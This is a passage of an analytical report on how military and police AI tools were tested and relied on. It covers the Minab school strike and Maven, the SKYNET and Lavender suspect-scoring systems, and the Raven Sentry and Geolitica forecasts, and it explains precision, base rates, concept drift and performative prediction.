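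One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. Low priority may partly explain this, since The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea rather than Iran's navy.

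An old record of this kind has an effect like concept drift, and nobody can detect the change by reading the entry's description of the site. The entry's age helps somewhat. If 1% of the buildings on a list change use each year, then of 1,000 entries that were correct when analysts made them, about 10 will be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten. Analysts can't tell from age alone which entries are wrong, but they can tell which parts of the list most need rechecking.

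The Pentagon's target-development platform did issue warnings about the age of intelligence, CNN's sources said. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If much of the list carried the same warning, commanders would have learned little from it about any single site, but they could still have struck the recently checked sites first.

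### The first day of the war

With Maven's help, the US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. According to Erfan, the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, leaving staff far less time to finalize the targets than in earlier conflicts. Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Centcom reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone began target vetting, an optional step in American procedure that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.

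Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, so fewer people were available to object. Centcom's own team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Associated Press reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) that the cuts also stopped work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and mosques. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office responsible, said it was well known that the list was out of date. A current list would have given the military a second chance to catch the error, because the people compiling it would have been looking for schools.

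News that bombs were falling on Tehran reached Minab at about 9:40, and teachers began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that documents civilian casualties, quotes a teacher who was in the schoolyard when the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16. A second missile hit the building less than a minute later. Some of the dead were parents who had come to collect their children.

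The Associated Press found from satellite images that munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound. This is consistent with the missiles hitting the targets their operators had chosen, including the school.

Counts of the dead vary, partly because many bodies were so badly damaged that only DNA tests could identify them.

| Who gave the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
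| Minab prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media, soon after the strike | 168 | Not separated |
| Iranian authorities, to The New York Times | At least 175 | Not separated |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported them | 182 | 168 |

The fourth figure comes second-hand from Human Rights Watch (2026). Airwars's count is probably the most reliable, because its researchers identified all 157 people by name. It also nearly matches the prosecutor's count, which replaced the official figure of 168 and includes an unborn child. CNN's figure may come from someone mistaking the earlier total of 168 for the number of children and then adding the adults.

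### Competing accounts of the cause

A preliminary military inquiry found in March that the US was responsible for the strike. Centcom officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting. A general from outside Centcom then led a fuller investigation, and members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since. The public knows of its findings only through officials who spoke anonymously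 to reporters.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the intelligence staff who built the target lists for overlooking changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab in a longer series that includes two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians, including seven children, in 2021.

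Six months after Albergotti's article, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for AI. Officials involved in the unreleased inquiry listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI as causes. Some Centcom personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. The headline of Erfan's summary, "Pentagon Blames AI", overstates these findings, in which AI is one of several causes.

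The two accounts are compatible. Albergotti's sources addressed whether AI had picked out the school. It almost certainly had not, since the entry was already on a list that people had drawn up. Bloomberg's sources addressed whether people checked that list less carefully because they had AI. This is plausible, but the public evidence for it is weaker. It depends on what unnamed staff said they had expected, and people who may face blame for a strike have a reason to remember trusting the software. Palantir has the opposite interest, and told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

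Reviewers had also passed the building for years without wartime time pressure. Removing Maven would not have corrected the database. The haste of late February mattered later in the process, when commanders had a warning about old intelligence and went ahead. A slower campaign would have given them more time to act on the warning, though they might still have ignored it.

Jack Shanahan, Maven's former director, criticized the commanders too, telling the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, so that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further, concluding that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war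 crime. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

### Relying on a check that nobody had validated

If Palantir's description of its responsibilities is right, Maven's job was to show the site on a map and help staff rank it and match a weapon to it. Nothing in the public record suggests that it did any of this badly. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that former officials likewise say the systems largely performed as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

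The staff who expected a warning were relying on a different function. They assumed that Maven would compare the file on each target with other evidence and alert them to any conflict. To validate that function, testers would need a set of sites that included some whose use had changed since analysts last described them, and would have to count how many of those the software flagged. No such test from before the war is publicly known. Palantir's documentation, as CSIS describes it, lists six baseline capabilities, including target management, computer-vision detections and generative AI. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not include checking whether target intelligence is still accurate.

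This is a more basic gap than a detector's poor performance in fog. A commander who uses a vehicle detector in fog at least has a test score from clear weather, and can argue about how far it applies in fog. There was no such score for the check on stale intelligence, and excellent results in recognising vehicles or ranking aircraft would not have been evidence about it.

Someone could easily make the assumption, because Palantir's documentation advertises a "live, synchronized view of the Battlespace", and a building's ten-year-old label can appear on the same map as a drone feed from ten seconds ago. The absence of a warning can also mean either that the software checked a site and found no problem or that it never checked. A user who believes that the check exists will take every unmarked target as cleared.

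The public accounts don't establish whether the target-development platform that issued the warnings commanders bypassed was part of Maven. If it was, the software did warn that the intelligence was old, and lacked only a way to detect that the site had become a school. If the platform was separate, its warnings may not have appeared in the program where staff planned the strikes. In the first case, the remedy would be different orders for commanders who ignore warnings, and in the second, it would be connecting the two systems so that staff see them.

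Combining more data would not have been enough either. Maven could draw on 179 sources, but it could compare the database entry with the analyst's note only if someone had connected the tool that held the note. Public information was also available, and some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. That would probably have worked for a school with its own website, but it would help less with a former barracks that displaced families had moved into a month earlier.

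### Human review of an old record

The US military says that commanders always make the final decision. How well this prevents mistakes depends on what they and their reviewers can see. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 10 mistakes, and a reviewer who checks each site against new images catches 70% of them. Three mistakes remain, and a second reviewer who does the same independently leaves about one. But if the reviewers read only the database entries, and those entries describe all ten sites as naval bases, all ten mistakes remain, however many people sign. Extra signatures may even make matters worse, because a target looks better supported when five people have approved it than when one has.

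Albergotti similarly argues that the reviewers in the Minab case, who had outdated information and no older images for comparison, had little reason for doubt. But the reported dates suggest that a careful reviewer with time to study the imagery could have recognised the school. According to The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, the imagery was seven years old, so it dated from about 2019. Bloomberg found the football pitch and playground markings in an image from 2018. If both reports are right, the picture on file may already have shown a school. The UN mission called the school "clearly identifiable".

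New images would therefore have been of little use without time to look at them, as would more time spent on the same database entry. Manson, in her account for GZERO Media, says the process behind commanders' decisions is moving so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. CSIS is more favourable, saying that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its figures on speed include exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. It offers no comparable measurement of rigour. Part of the work of those 2,000 people was surely moving data between systems, which software can do well. Some of it may have been noticing that a record looked wrong, and a comparison of speed would not show whether anyone was still doing that.

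Centcom was also slow to let others learn from the error. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally carry out a full review of the images and intelligence after a noteworthy strike, but Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered one for Minab by early July. Only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved, although the material might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. A US official disputed that this was neglect and said the independent inquiry was meant to replace the usual review. The campaign continued and had struck 13,000 targets by the end of its first month. There is no public estimate of how many other entries on the target list were as old as the one for Minab.

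### The checks Palantir added

After the strike, according to Erfan, Palantir gave Maven new capabilities that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that should disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan thinks these fix the gap that the investigators described. That seems fair, but adding a function later does not prove that Palantir had promised it earlier. According to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), the company was presenting civilian protection as a selling point by November.

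Erfan's account mentions no test of the new checks. The staff have more reason to expect Maven to catch stale intelligence than they had in February, but without test results nobody outside can say how much more. The most useful figures would be the checks' recall on sites that had changed use and their false-positive rate on sites that had not, with separate results for sites with no internet presence.

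A test of the software alone could still mislead. Suppose reviewers working unaided catch 50% of outdated targets and the new check catches 40%. If they catch errors independently, together they catch 70%. But if the reviewers stop looking because the software now does it, the figure falls to 40%, which is worse than before the check was added. Testers would have to measure reviewers and software working together, at the pace of a real campaign. They would also have to record what commanders do with the flags, since the commanders in February already had correct warnings.

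## Scoring people as suspects: SKYNET and Lavender

A careful reviewer could have recognised the Minab school in a photograph, but membership of an armed group seldom shows in one. Intelligence services therefore look for indirect signs, such as whom people phone and where they travel, and software can score a whole population on these signs. The best-known examples are SKYNET, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran on phone records from Pakistan, and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza.

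### How SKYNET worked

Most of what is public about SKYNET comes from The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of 20 slides that NSA analysts prepared in June 2012 and Edward Snowden later leaked. The analysts wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had the phone identities of a few couriers and looked for other phones in Pakistan that "behave similarly". They used only metadata, which records when and where people use a phone and whom they contact, but not what they say.

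The search covered about 55 million "selectors" that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. A selector is a phone identity, and one person may have several. The software calculated 80 features of travel and phone use for each selector. A second 2012 presentation, which The Intercept (2015) described, lists some warning signs: overnight trips, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and a phone that only receives calls.

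The analysts first averaged the features of the known couriers and ranked other phones by how close they came to that average, but this worked badly. They then trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Each tree sorts phones using a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, and the forest combines the trees' votes into a score.

They had seven pairs of phone number and SIM identity for testing. They held out one pair at a time, trained the model on the other six and a random selection of Pakistani phones, and checked how highly it ranked the held-out pair. They assumed that none of the 100,000 random phones belonged to a courier. That is a safe assumption, because even if there were 1,000 couriers among the 55 million, a random 100,000 would include only about two.

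| Model | Ordinary phones wrongly flagged when half the couriers are found | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% or 43%, depending on the features | Not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest with extra training phones | 0.008% | 21 |

The extra training phones came from NSA intelligence reports containing the word "courier". The analysts kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns.

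### From error rates to precision

A false-positive rate of 0.18% sounds excellent, but an analyst looking at a flagged phone needs to know the precision, the chance that it belongs to a courier. Suppose the tool examines N phones, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f. There are N × b couriers' phones, of which it flags N × b × r. There are N × (1 − b) other phones, of which it flags N × (1 − b) × f. Precision is the couriers' share of all the flags, and N cancels:

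precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule. Nobody outside the NSA knows b, so suppose 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers. At 50% recall, the random forest finds 50 of them. It also flags 0.18% of the other phones, or about 99,000. Precision is therefore 50 / 99,050, or 0.05%, which means about one flag in 2,000 is correct. If there were 1,000 couriers, precision would still be only 0.5%. In both cases, the tool would classify more than 99.8% of all phones correctly.

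Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) describes the 99,000 as people, though strictly the figure counts phone identities. The figure also depends on the higher of the random forest's two error rates. At the lower rate, 0.008%, false flags fall to 4,400 and precision rises more than twentyfold to 1.1%, which still means 88 wrong flags for each right one.

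The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (r / f)

With a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.18%, r / f is about 278. A flag therefore makes the odds that a phone belongs to a courier 278 times higher, which is strong evidence by most standards. The odds still remain low because they start at about one in 550,000. In the next table, the tool and the 100 couriers stay the same, and only the number of other people examined changes.

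| Phones examined | Couriers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 million, the whole population | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 500,000, such as regular travellers on certain roads | 50 | 900 | 5% |
| 5,000, already under suspicion for other reasons | 50 | 9 | 85% |

A tool that is useless for searching a country could therefore be very useful for sorting a list of suspects, though probably less so than the last row implies. That row uses a false-positive rate of 0.18%, which the analysts measured on random Pakistanis, most of whom do not travel like couriers. People come under suspicion partly because they travel a lot, change phones or know militants, so innocent suspects are harder to tell apart from couriers. If the tool wrongly flagged 5% of them, there would be 245 false flags instead of 9, and precision would be 17%.

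The analysts had seen something similar in their own tests. In early experiments, their first detector had an equal error rate of 10–20%, meaning that at one threshold it missed that share of couriers and wrongly flagged the same share of other phones. When they then compared the couriers with phones that had stayed in Afghanistan and Pakistan, they noted that performance was "much worse".

Narrowing SKYNET's search to suspects would not remove every mistake, as one of its top results shows. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his work required him to travel and contact militants. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. It also lists a number for him in a US database of suspected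 terrorists, so he had apparently been a suspect before SKYNET scored him and would have been among the 5,000.

The score measured how closely a person's behaviour resembled a courier's, and people in some other jobs behave in much the same way. Zaidan did move and use his phone as a courier might, so in a sense the software had worked as its developers intended. Other high scorers included members of Pakistan's intelligence service.

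### Criticism of the test

In 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued in Ars Technica that a flaw in how the NSA trained the programme's algorithm made its results unsound, according to the summary in Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. Their main expert was Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic".

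Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes Ball as objecting that there were very few known terrorists to train and test on, and that if the NSA used the same records for both, its assessment was worthless. He was milder with SC Magazine, saying that the random forest was a good algorithm but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

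The small number of couriers is the more serious problem. To find half of the seven couriers, the analysts had to set the threshold at about the middle courier's score. The false-positive rate is then the share of random phones that scored higher than that courier. A rate of 0.18% means that 180 of the 100,000 phones did, and the drop to 0.008% means that only eight did. Both rates depend heavily on one or two couriers, and a different seven could have given very different results.

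Another number on the slides suggests that the couriers' ranks varied widely. The analysts divided 1 by each held-out courier's rank and averaged the results, which gave about 1/10. The middle courier ranked somewhere around 180th, so this average doesn't mean that a typical courier came tenth. One courier in second place and another in fifth would produce nearly the whole average, wherever the other five ranked.

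Ball's point about reusing records applies only in part, because the analysts held out each courier before testing. But they do not rule out two kinds of leakage between the training and test data. They do not say whether they counted false alarms on the same random phones they used in training. If they did, the forest had already learned to treat those phones as harmless, and the real false-positive rate would be higher than reported. They also do not say whether the seven pairs belonged to seven people. If one courier used two of the SIM cards, holding out one would have left the other in the training data.

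The analysts' best evidence from outside this test was that 21 of the top 500 phones were already under surveillance, about 33 times as many as expected by chance. This shows that the forest had learned something about whom the NSA found interesting, but it is weaker than evidence of guilt because the NSA had chosen those phones on suspicion. Leakage is possible here too, since phones taken from intelligence reports were probably already under surveillance and the analysts do not mention removing them from the ranking. They called their results preliminary and wrote that "much remains" to be done.

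### Were the scores more than leads?

The title of a Privacy International piece says that SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people, but no public evidence ties a SKYNET score to a particular strike. Martin Robbins of the Guardian questioned whether targeting decisions used the scores at all, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, which considers it more likely that such tools were one of several sources. In another set of slides, listed in ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), the process ends with "analytic triage", which suggests that people sorted through the results.

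The numbers support this reply. Popular Science puts deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, so the US can't have been attacking everyone on a list of 99,000. The courier slides also concentrate on the 500 highest scores, which a team of analysts could review by hand. The 99,000 figure is correct for one threshold, but there is no sign that the NSA acted on everyone who scored above it.

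Michael Hayden, the former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His statement shows that phone records mattered in strikes, but not that SKYNET supplied them. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used SKYNET's identifications.

Even if a score is only a lead, whether it is good enough depends on how the lead is followed up. If one lead in 90 is right, an analyst might reasonably check all 90 when each check takes ten minutes with an existing file, but if each check means searching a home, 89 families are searched for nothing. A score can also affect how the analyst reads the file. For example, a journalist's trip to meet a militant looks more suspicious to someone who has just seen the journalist's name at the top of a list.

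### What is known about Lavender

Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose the score above which a person could become a target. UPI (2024) puts the number of alleged Hamas targets at 37,000.

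Some of the method had been public for a year. In February 2023 Col. Yoav, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk about a tool "for finding new terrorists". The Jerusalem Post quotes him explaining that the unit took known groups, worked out their close personal connections, calculated relevant features and ranked people. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this tool was Lavender or one built on the same technology.

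Human Rights Watch identifies the technique in the talk as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers have a list of known members and a much larger group whose status nobody has established. The model learns to tell the listed people from everyone else, and the unlisted people who look most like the listed ones get high scores. In the textbook version, this works because

p(listed | x) = c × p(member | x)

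where x is a person's data and c is the share of all members who are on the list. Ranking people by their chance of being listed then also ranks them by their chance of being members. But c has to be the same whatever a member's data look like. If the army mostly knows about members who use their phones a lot, the model will favour heavy phone users and miss quieter members.

This kind of training also makes testing difficult. When the model flags an unlisted person, it may have found a hidden member or made a mistake. The data can't show which, so somebody has to investigate a sample of flagged people.

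The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that Lavender works this way. According to The Washington Times (2024), they said on the day the report appeared that they did not use AI to designate people as targets. In a reply to the Guardian, they denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) added that a person's inclusion in the database can't be the sole basis for an attack. They said an analyst has to examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

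The blanket denial is hard to reconcile with Yoav's talk. The claim about procedure could accurately describe the rules, while the sources describe what officers did in practice. In the Longreads extract (2024), one source said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male nurse mistaken for a fighter.

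Outsiders have established little since. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tool, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems. According to The Jerusalem Post, The Washington Post later reported that senior Israeli officers had disagreed about the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether it received enough scrutiny.

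The debate in 2026 has focused more on law and purpose. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. No independent test of Lavender's accuracy appears to be public, and the IDF has not published its own.

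### The 90% figure

The only reported accuracy figure for Lavender is about 90%. According to Abraham's sources, officers got this figure by checking a sample of the system's results, and the army then approved its wide use. If they drew the sample from people the system had marked, as seems likely, the figure measures precision (the share of marked people who were marked correctly) and doesn't show how many Hamas members Lavender missed.

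If Lavender's precision was 90% across the whole list of 37,000 people, 3,700 of them were listed by mistake. In Gaza's population of about 2.3 million, that is a false-positive rate of roughly 0.16%, almost the same as SKYNET's 0.18%. Lavender's precision could still be 90% because the people it looked for were much more common. The IDF puts Hamas's strength at tens of thousands of militants, or one or two in every hundred residents, while al-Qaeda's couriers were perhaps a few in a million.

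But the 90% applies only to the threshold at which officers took the sample. Suppose that threshold was a score of 80, which marked 20,000 people, 18,000 of them operatives. A commander then lowers it to 60 to get more targets, adding 17,000 people. If half of these are operatives, precision over the whole list falls to 72%, and the number wrongly marked rises from 2,000 to 10,500. If only a tenth are, precision falls to 53%. The original sample can't show which is closer to the truth, because it included nobody with a score between 60 and 79.

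Checking the sample at the lower threshold would have been safer. If officers had kept each person's score, they could then have calculated the precision at any higher threshold, provided enough of the sample scored above it.

Changing the definition of "operative" can change the figure even if the threshold stays the same. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting, so its employees included police and clerks. Suppose officers check 500 marked people and count 450 as correct because they had some tie to Hamas, but 100 of those worked only for its civilian government. Precision is 90% under the broad definition and 70% if "operative" means a fighter. The IDF's rules for targeting people require membership of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or direct participation in hostilities, so the 70% figure is the relevant one.

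The training labels reportedly had this problem. According to Fortune's summary of the investigation, the examples of operatives included civil-defence workers, whose job is rescue. A model trained on those labels treats a rescue worker's patterns of phone use and movement as signs of being an operative. If the officers who check the sample use the same broad definition, they will count each rescue worker the model flags as a correct identification.

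Raising the threshold would not fix this. It removes people with less certain scores, but a rescue worker who closely resembles the rescue workers in the training data may still score 95. Human Rights Watch has a related concern about Israel's broad legal definitions of terrorism, which the military has used to ban Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. It does not claim to know whether Lavender's developers used those definitions.

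### Phone records in a war

The war also changed what phone records meant. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, described a "target machine" much like Lavender. According to Human Rights Watch, the book's signs of suspicion included repeatedly changing phones or addresses. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours. Families who moved from shelter to shelter and borrowed or replaced phones now showed the same signs.

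Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose that 1.5% of residents are operatives and that, before the war, 20% of operatives and 1% of everyone else changed phone or address often. Someone who did so had a 23% chance of being an operative. If the shares rise to 80% and 60% after the evacuation order, that chance drops to 2%, barely above the 1.5% base rate. This is concept drift, and a sample checked before the order would not have revealed it.

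Nobody outside the Israeli military knows whether Lavender used this sign or how much weight it had. A model that combines many signs would also be less affected than this example suggests. The developers could retrain the model to ignore the changes of address, but they would need recent data on people whose status was reliably known. RUSI found no indication that the army was correcting the model while using it.

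## Forecasting attacks and crimes: Raven Sentry and Geolitica

An officer would have to investigate a person to find out whether Lavender was right about them. Anyone can see whether a forecast attack or crime happens, but once soldiers or police have acted on the warning, it is hard to say what would have happened otherwise.

### Raven Sentry

In 2019, as the US prepared to leave Afghanistan, the NATO headquarters in Kabul was losing the informants, aircraft and analysts it relied on for warning of attacks. Its intelligence staff wanted software to fill part of the gap. The result, Raven Sentry, forecast insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres, ideally at least 48 hours ahead. Spahr (2024), who was chief of staff of the intelligence section until July 2020, describes the system in *Raven Sentry*.

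Analysts at the special operations headquarters built Raven Sentry with engineers from Silicon Valley. The engineers had no security clearance, so the team used only unclassified data. They trained the model on three databases of past attacks, then had it monitor 17 commercial sources of geographic data along with news reports and social media. Satellite images proved more useful than social media posts, which were patchy and imprecise.

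Many of the analysts had served several tours and knew what tended to come before an attack. Fighters moved along old infiltration routes, activity picked up around certain mosques, madrassas and staging areas, and shopkeepers who expected trouble closed early. A political meeting could raise the risk because it offered a target. Attacks were also more likely when the temperature was above 40°F (about 4°C), less than 30% of the moon was lit and it was not raining. The system usually issued a warning only when several signs coincided. Insurgents sometimes struck in the same places, at the same time of year and with the same weapons as they had against Soviet forces in the 1980s.

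In October 2020, when the system began running full-time, analysts put its accuracy at about 70%. Spahr does not say how they counted a hit or what they compared the figure with. Like Maven's scores, it could be precision or recall. In the other test result he gives, the model responded to more than 41 attacks in five historically violent provinces, in most cases over 48 hours ahead. That is evidence about recall, but it does not show how many warnings were not followed by an attack. The team deliberately accepted some false alarms, as doctors do in cancer screening.

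Even if the 70% is precision, it means little without a baseline. Raven Sentry's reports gave windows of time, such as 1 to 12 July for Jalalabad. If insurgents attack a town at random, once every ten days on average, a 12-day window picked blindly will contain at least one attack 70% of the time (1 − e^(−1.2)). If they attack once every 100 days on average, it will contain one only 11% of the time. A precision of 70% would therefore be no better than chance in the first town but much better in the second. Spahr gives no attack rates, so the 70% can't be compared with chance.

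The withdrawal that prompted the project probably also made its warning signs less reliable. The historical data covered 18 years in which coalition forces were present, and one of the warning signs was the behaviour of friendly forces. As those forces left, fighters who no longer feared aircraft had less reason to wait for dark nights or keep to back routes. By August 2021 the Taliban were capturing provincial capitals, and a market might have closed early because an army was approaching, not because a raid was coming. The satellite data kept arriving, but its relationship to attacks probably changed, a problem called concept drift. This is an inference from the list of signs, as Spahr reports no accuracy figure for the ten months between October 2020 and the end of the war.

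### Geolitica in Plainfield

Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, sold American police departments daily forecasts of where and when crimes would occur. Journalists at the news site The Markup found its predictions for dozens of cities on an unsecured server. They also obtained crime reports and records of where officers had patrolled for one of those cities, Plainfield, New Jersey. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains how they used this data to test the software.

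Geolitica made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield between 25 February and 18 December 2018, or 80 a day. Each gave a type of crime, a box about 500 feet across and a police shift of just over 11 hours. The journalists removed the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the box during the shift, since a patrol might have prevented the crime. They counted a remaining prediction as correct if the police had a report of that type of crime in that box during that shift. To be generous, they widened the boxes to 600 feet.

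| Type of crime | Predictions without a patrol | Share that matched a report | Reported crimes that the software predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | About 10,100 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | Under 0.5% | 34 of 336 |

Precision was bound to be very low, because there were 80 boxes a day and only 336 crimes in total. Even a perfect forecaster would have matched a crime on only about 1.4% of predictions, or somewhat more where boxes overlapped. Many crimes also go unreported, so some predictions counted as wrong may have been right.

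The Markup concludes that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". A rough calculation suggests that this is fair for burglaries but too harsh for robberies and assaults. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 465 of the wider boxes. A box picked at random for one shift would have matched a robbery or assault about 0.05% of the time, so the software did roughly twelve times better than chance. For burglaries it did about twice as well as chance. But chance is a weak comparison because crime clusters heavily. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. An officer who went back to the previous year's worst corners would also easily beat chance, and The Markup did not test a rule like that.

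Geolitica did not respond to the findings, and was already preparing to close. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police, who did not believe the department had "really used it that often, if at all". Geolitica's website did carry praise from a Plainfield sergeant, who described a robbery ten feet from a prediction, but a few such hits are to be expected with 80 boxes a day.

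Geolitica had also warned the police in Elgin, Illinois, that its software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime". Plainfield was arguably such a community, with about half of Elgin's population and never more than 22 reported crimes of all types in a day, but the company still sold it a subscription.

Raven Sentry's score of 70% and Geolitica's of under 0.5% are not directly comparable, because the two tools faced very different tasks. A Raven Sentry forecast could cover a whole town for 12 days, while a Geolitica prediction covered a city block for one shift. The scores also depend heavily on what counts as a match. When The Markup accepted a report of any type of crime as a match, Geolitica's score for the same predictions rose to 18%. A fair comparison would measure how far each tool beat a simple baseline, but Spahr does not give the figures needed.

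The two scores also reflect different responses to the warnings. Plainfield's officers ignored nearly all of theirs, so the test there roughly measured what happens when nobody acts on a warning. Raven Sentry helped operators decide where to send surveillance and strike aircraft.

### Warnings that change the outcome

Suppose Raven Sentry warns of an attack, patrols arrive, and the insurgents see them and go home. The warning prevented the attack, but anyone scoring it will mark it as false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an everyday example of a forecast changing the outcome, in which a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and it fills up. Sometimes forecasters hope to be wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that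 they can help them graduate.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a formal definition. A prediction is performative if using the model changes the distribution of cases that it then meets. The model's error in use is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that arises once people use a model with those settings, and Risk for the average error on that distribution. Testers ordinarily treat the distribution as fixed. The symbol θ appears twice in this formula because a new model changes both the forecasts and the events that testers compare them with.

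An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. A town has a 70% chance of an attack if nobody responds. The commander sends patrols in proportion to the forecast, and the patrols sent for each ten points of forecast probability cut the chance of an attack by five points. If a tool forecasts 70%, the patrols lower the chance to 35%, so over many such towns the tool looks badly overconfident. If another tool forecasts 47%, the patrols lower the chance to about 47%, so that tool looks perfectly calibrated. But the lower forecast brings fewer patrols, so a commander who chose the tool with the better calibration would see more attacks.

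Retraining can make this worse, because each prevented attack enters the new training data as a false alarm. The retrained model may then treat the signs that prompted the patrols as harmless. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that repeated retraining can settle on a model that looks optimal on the data it helped to produce, even though a better one exists.

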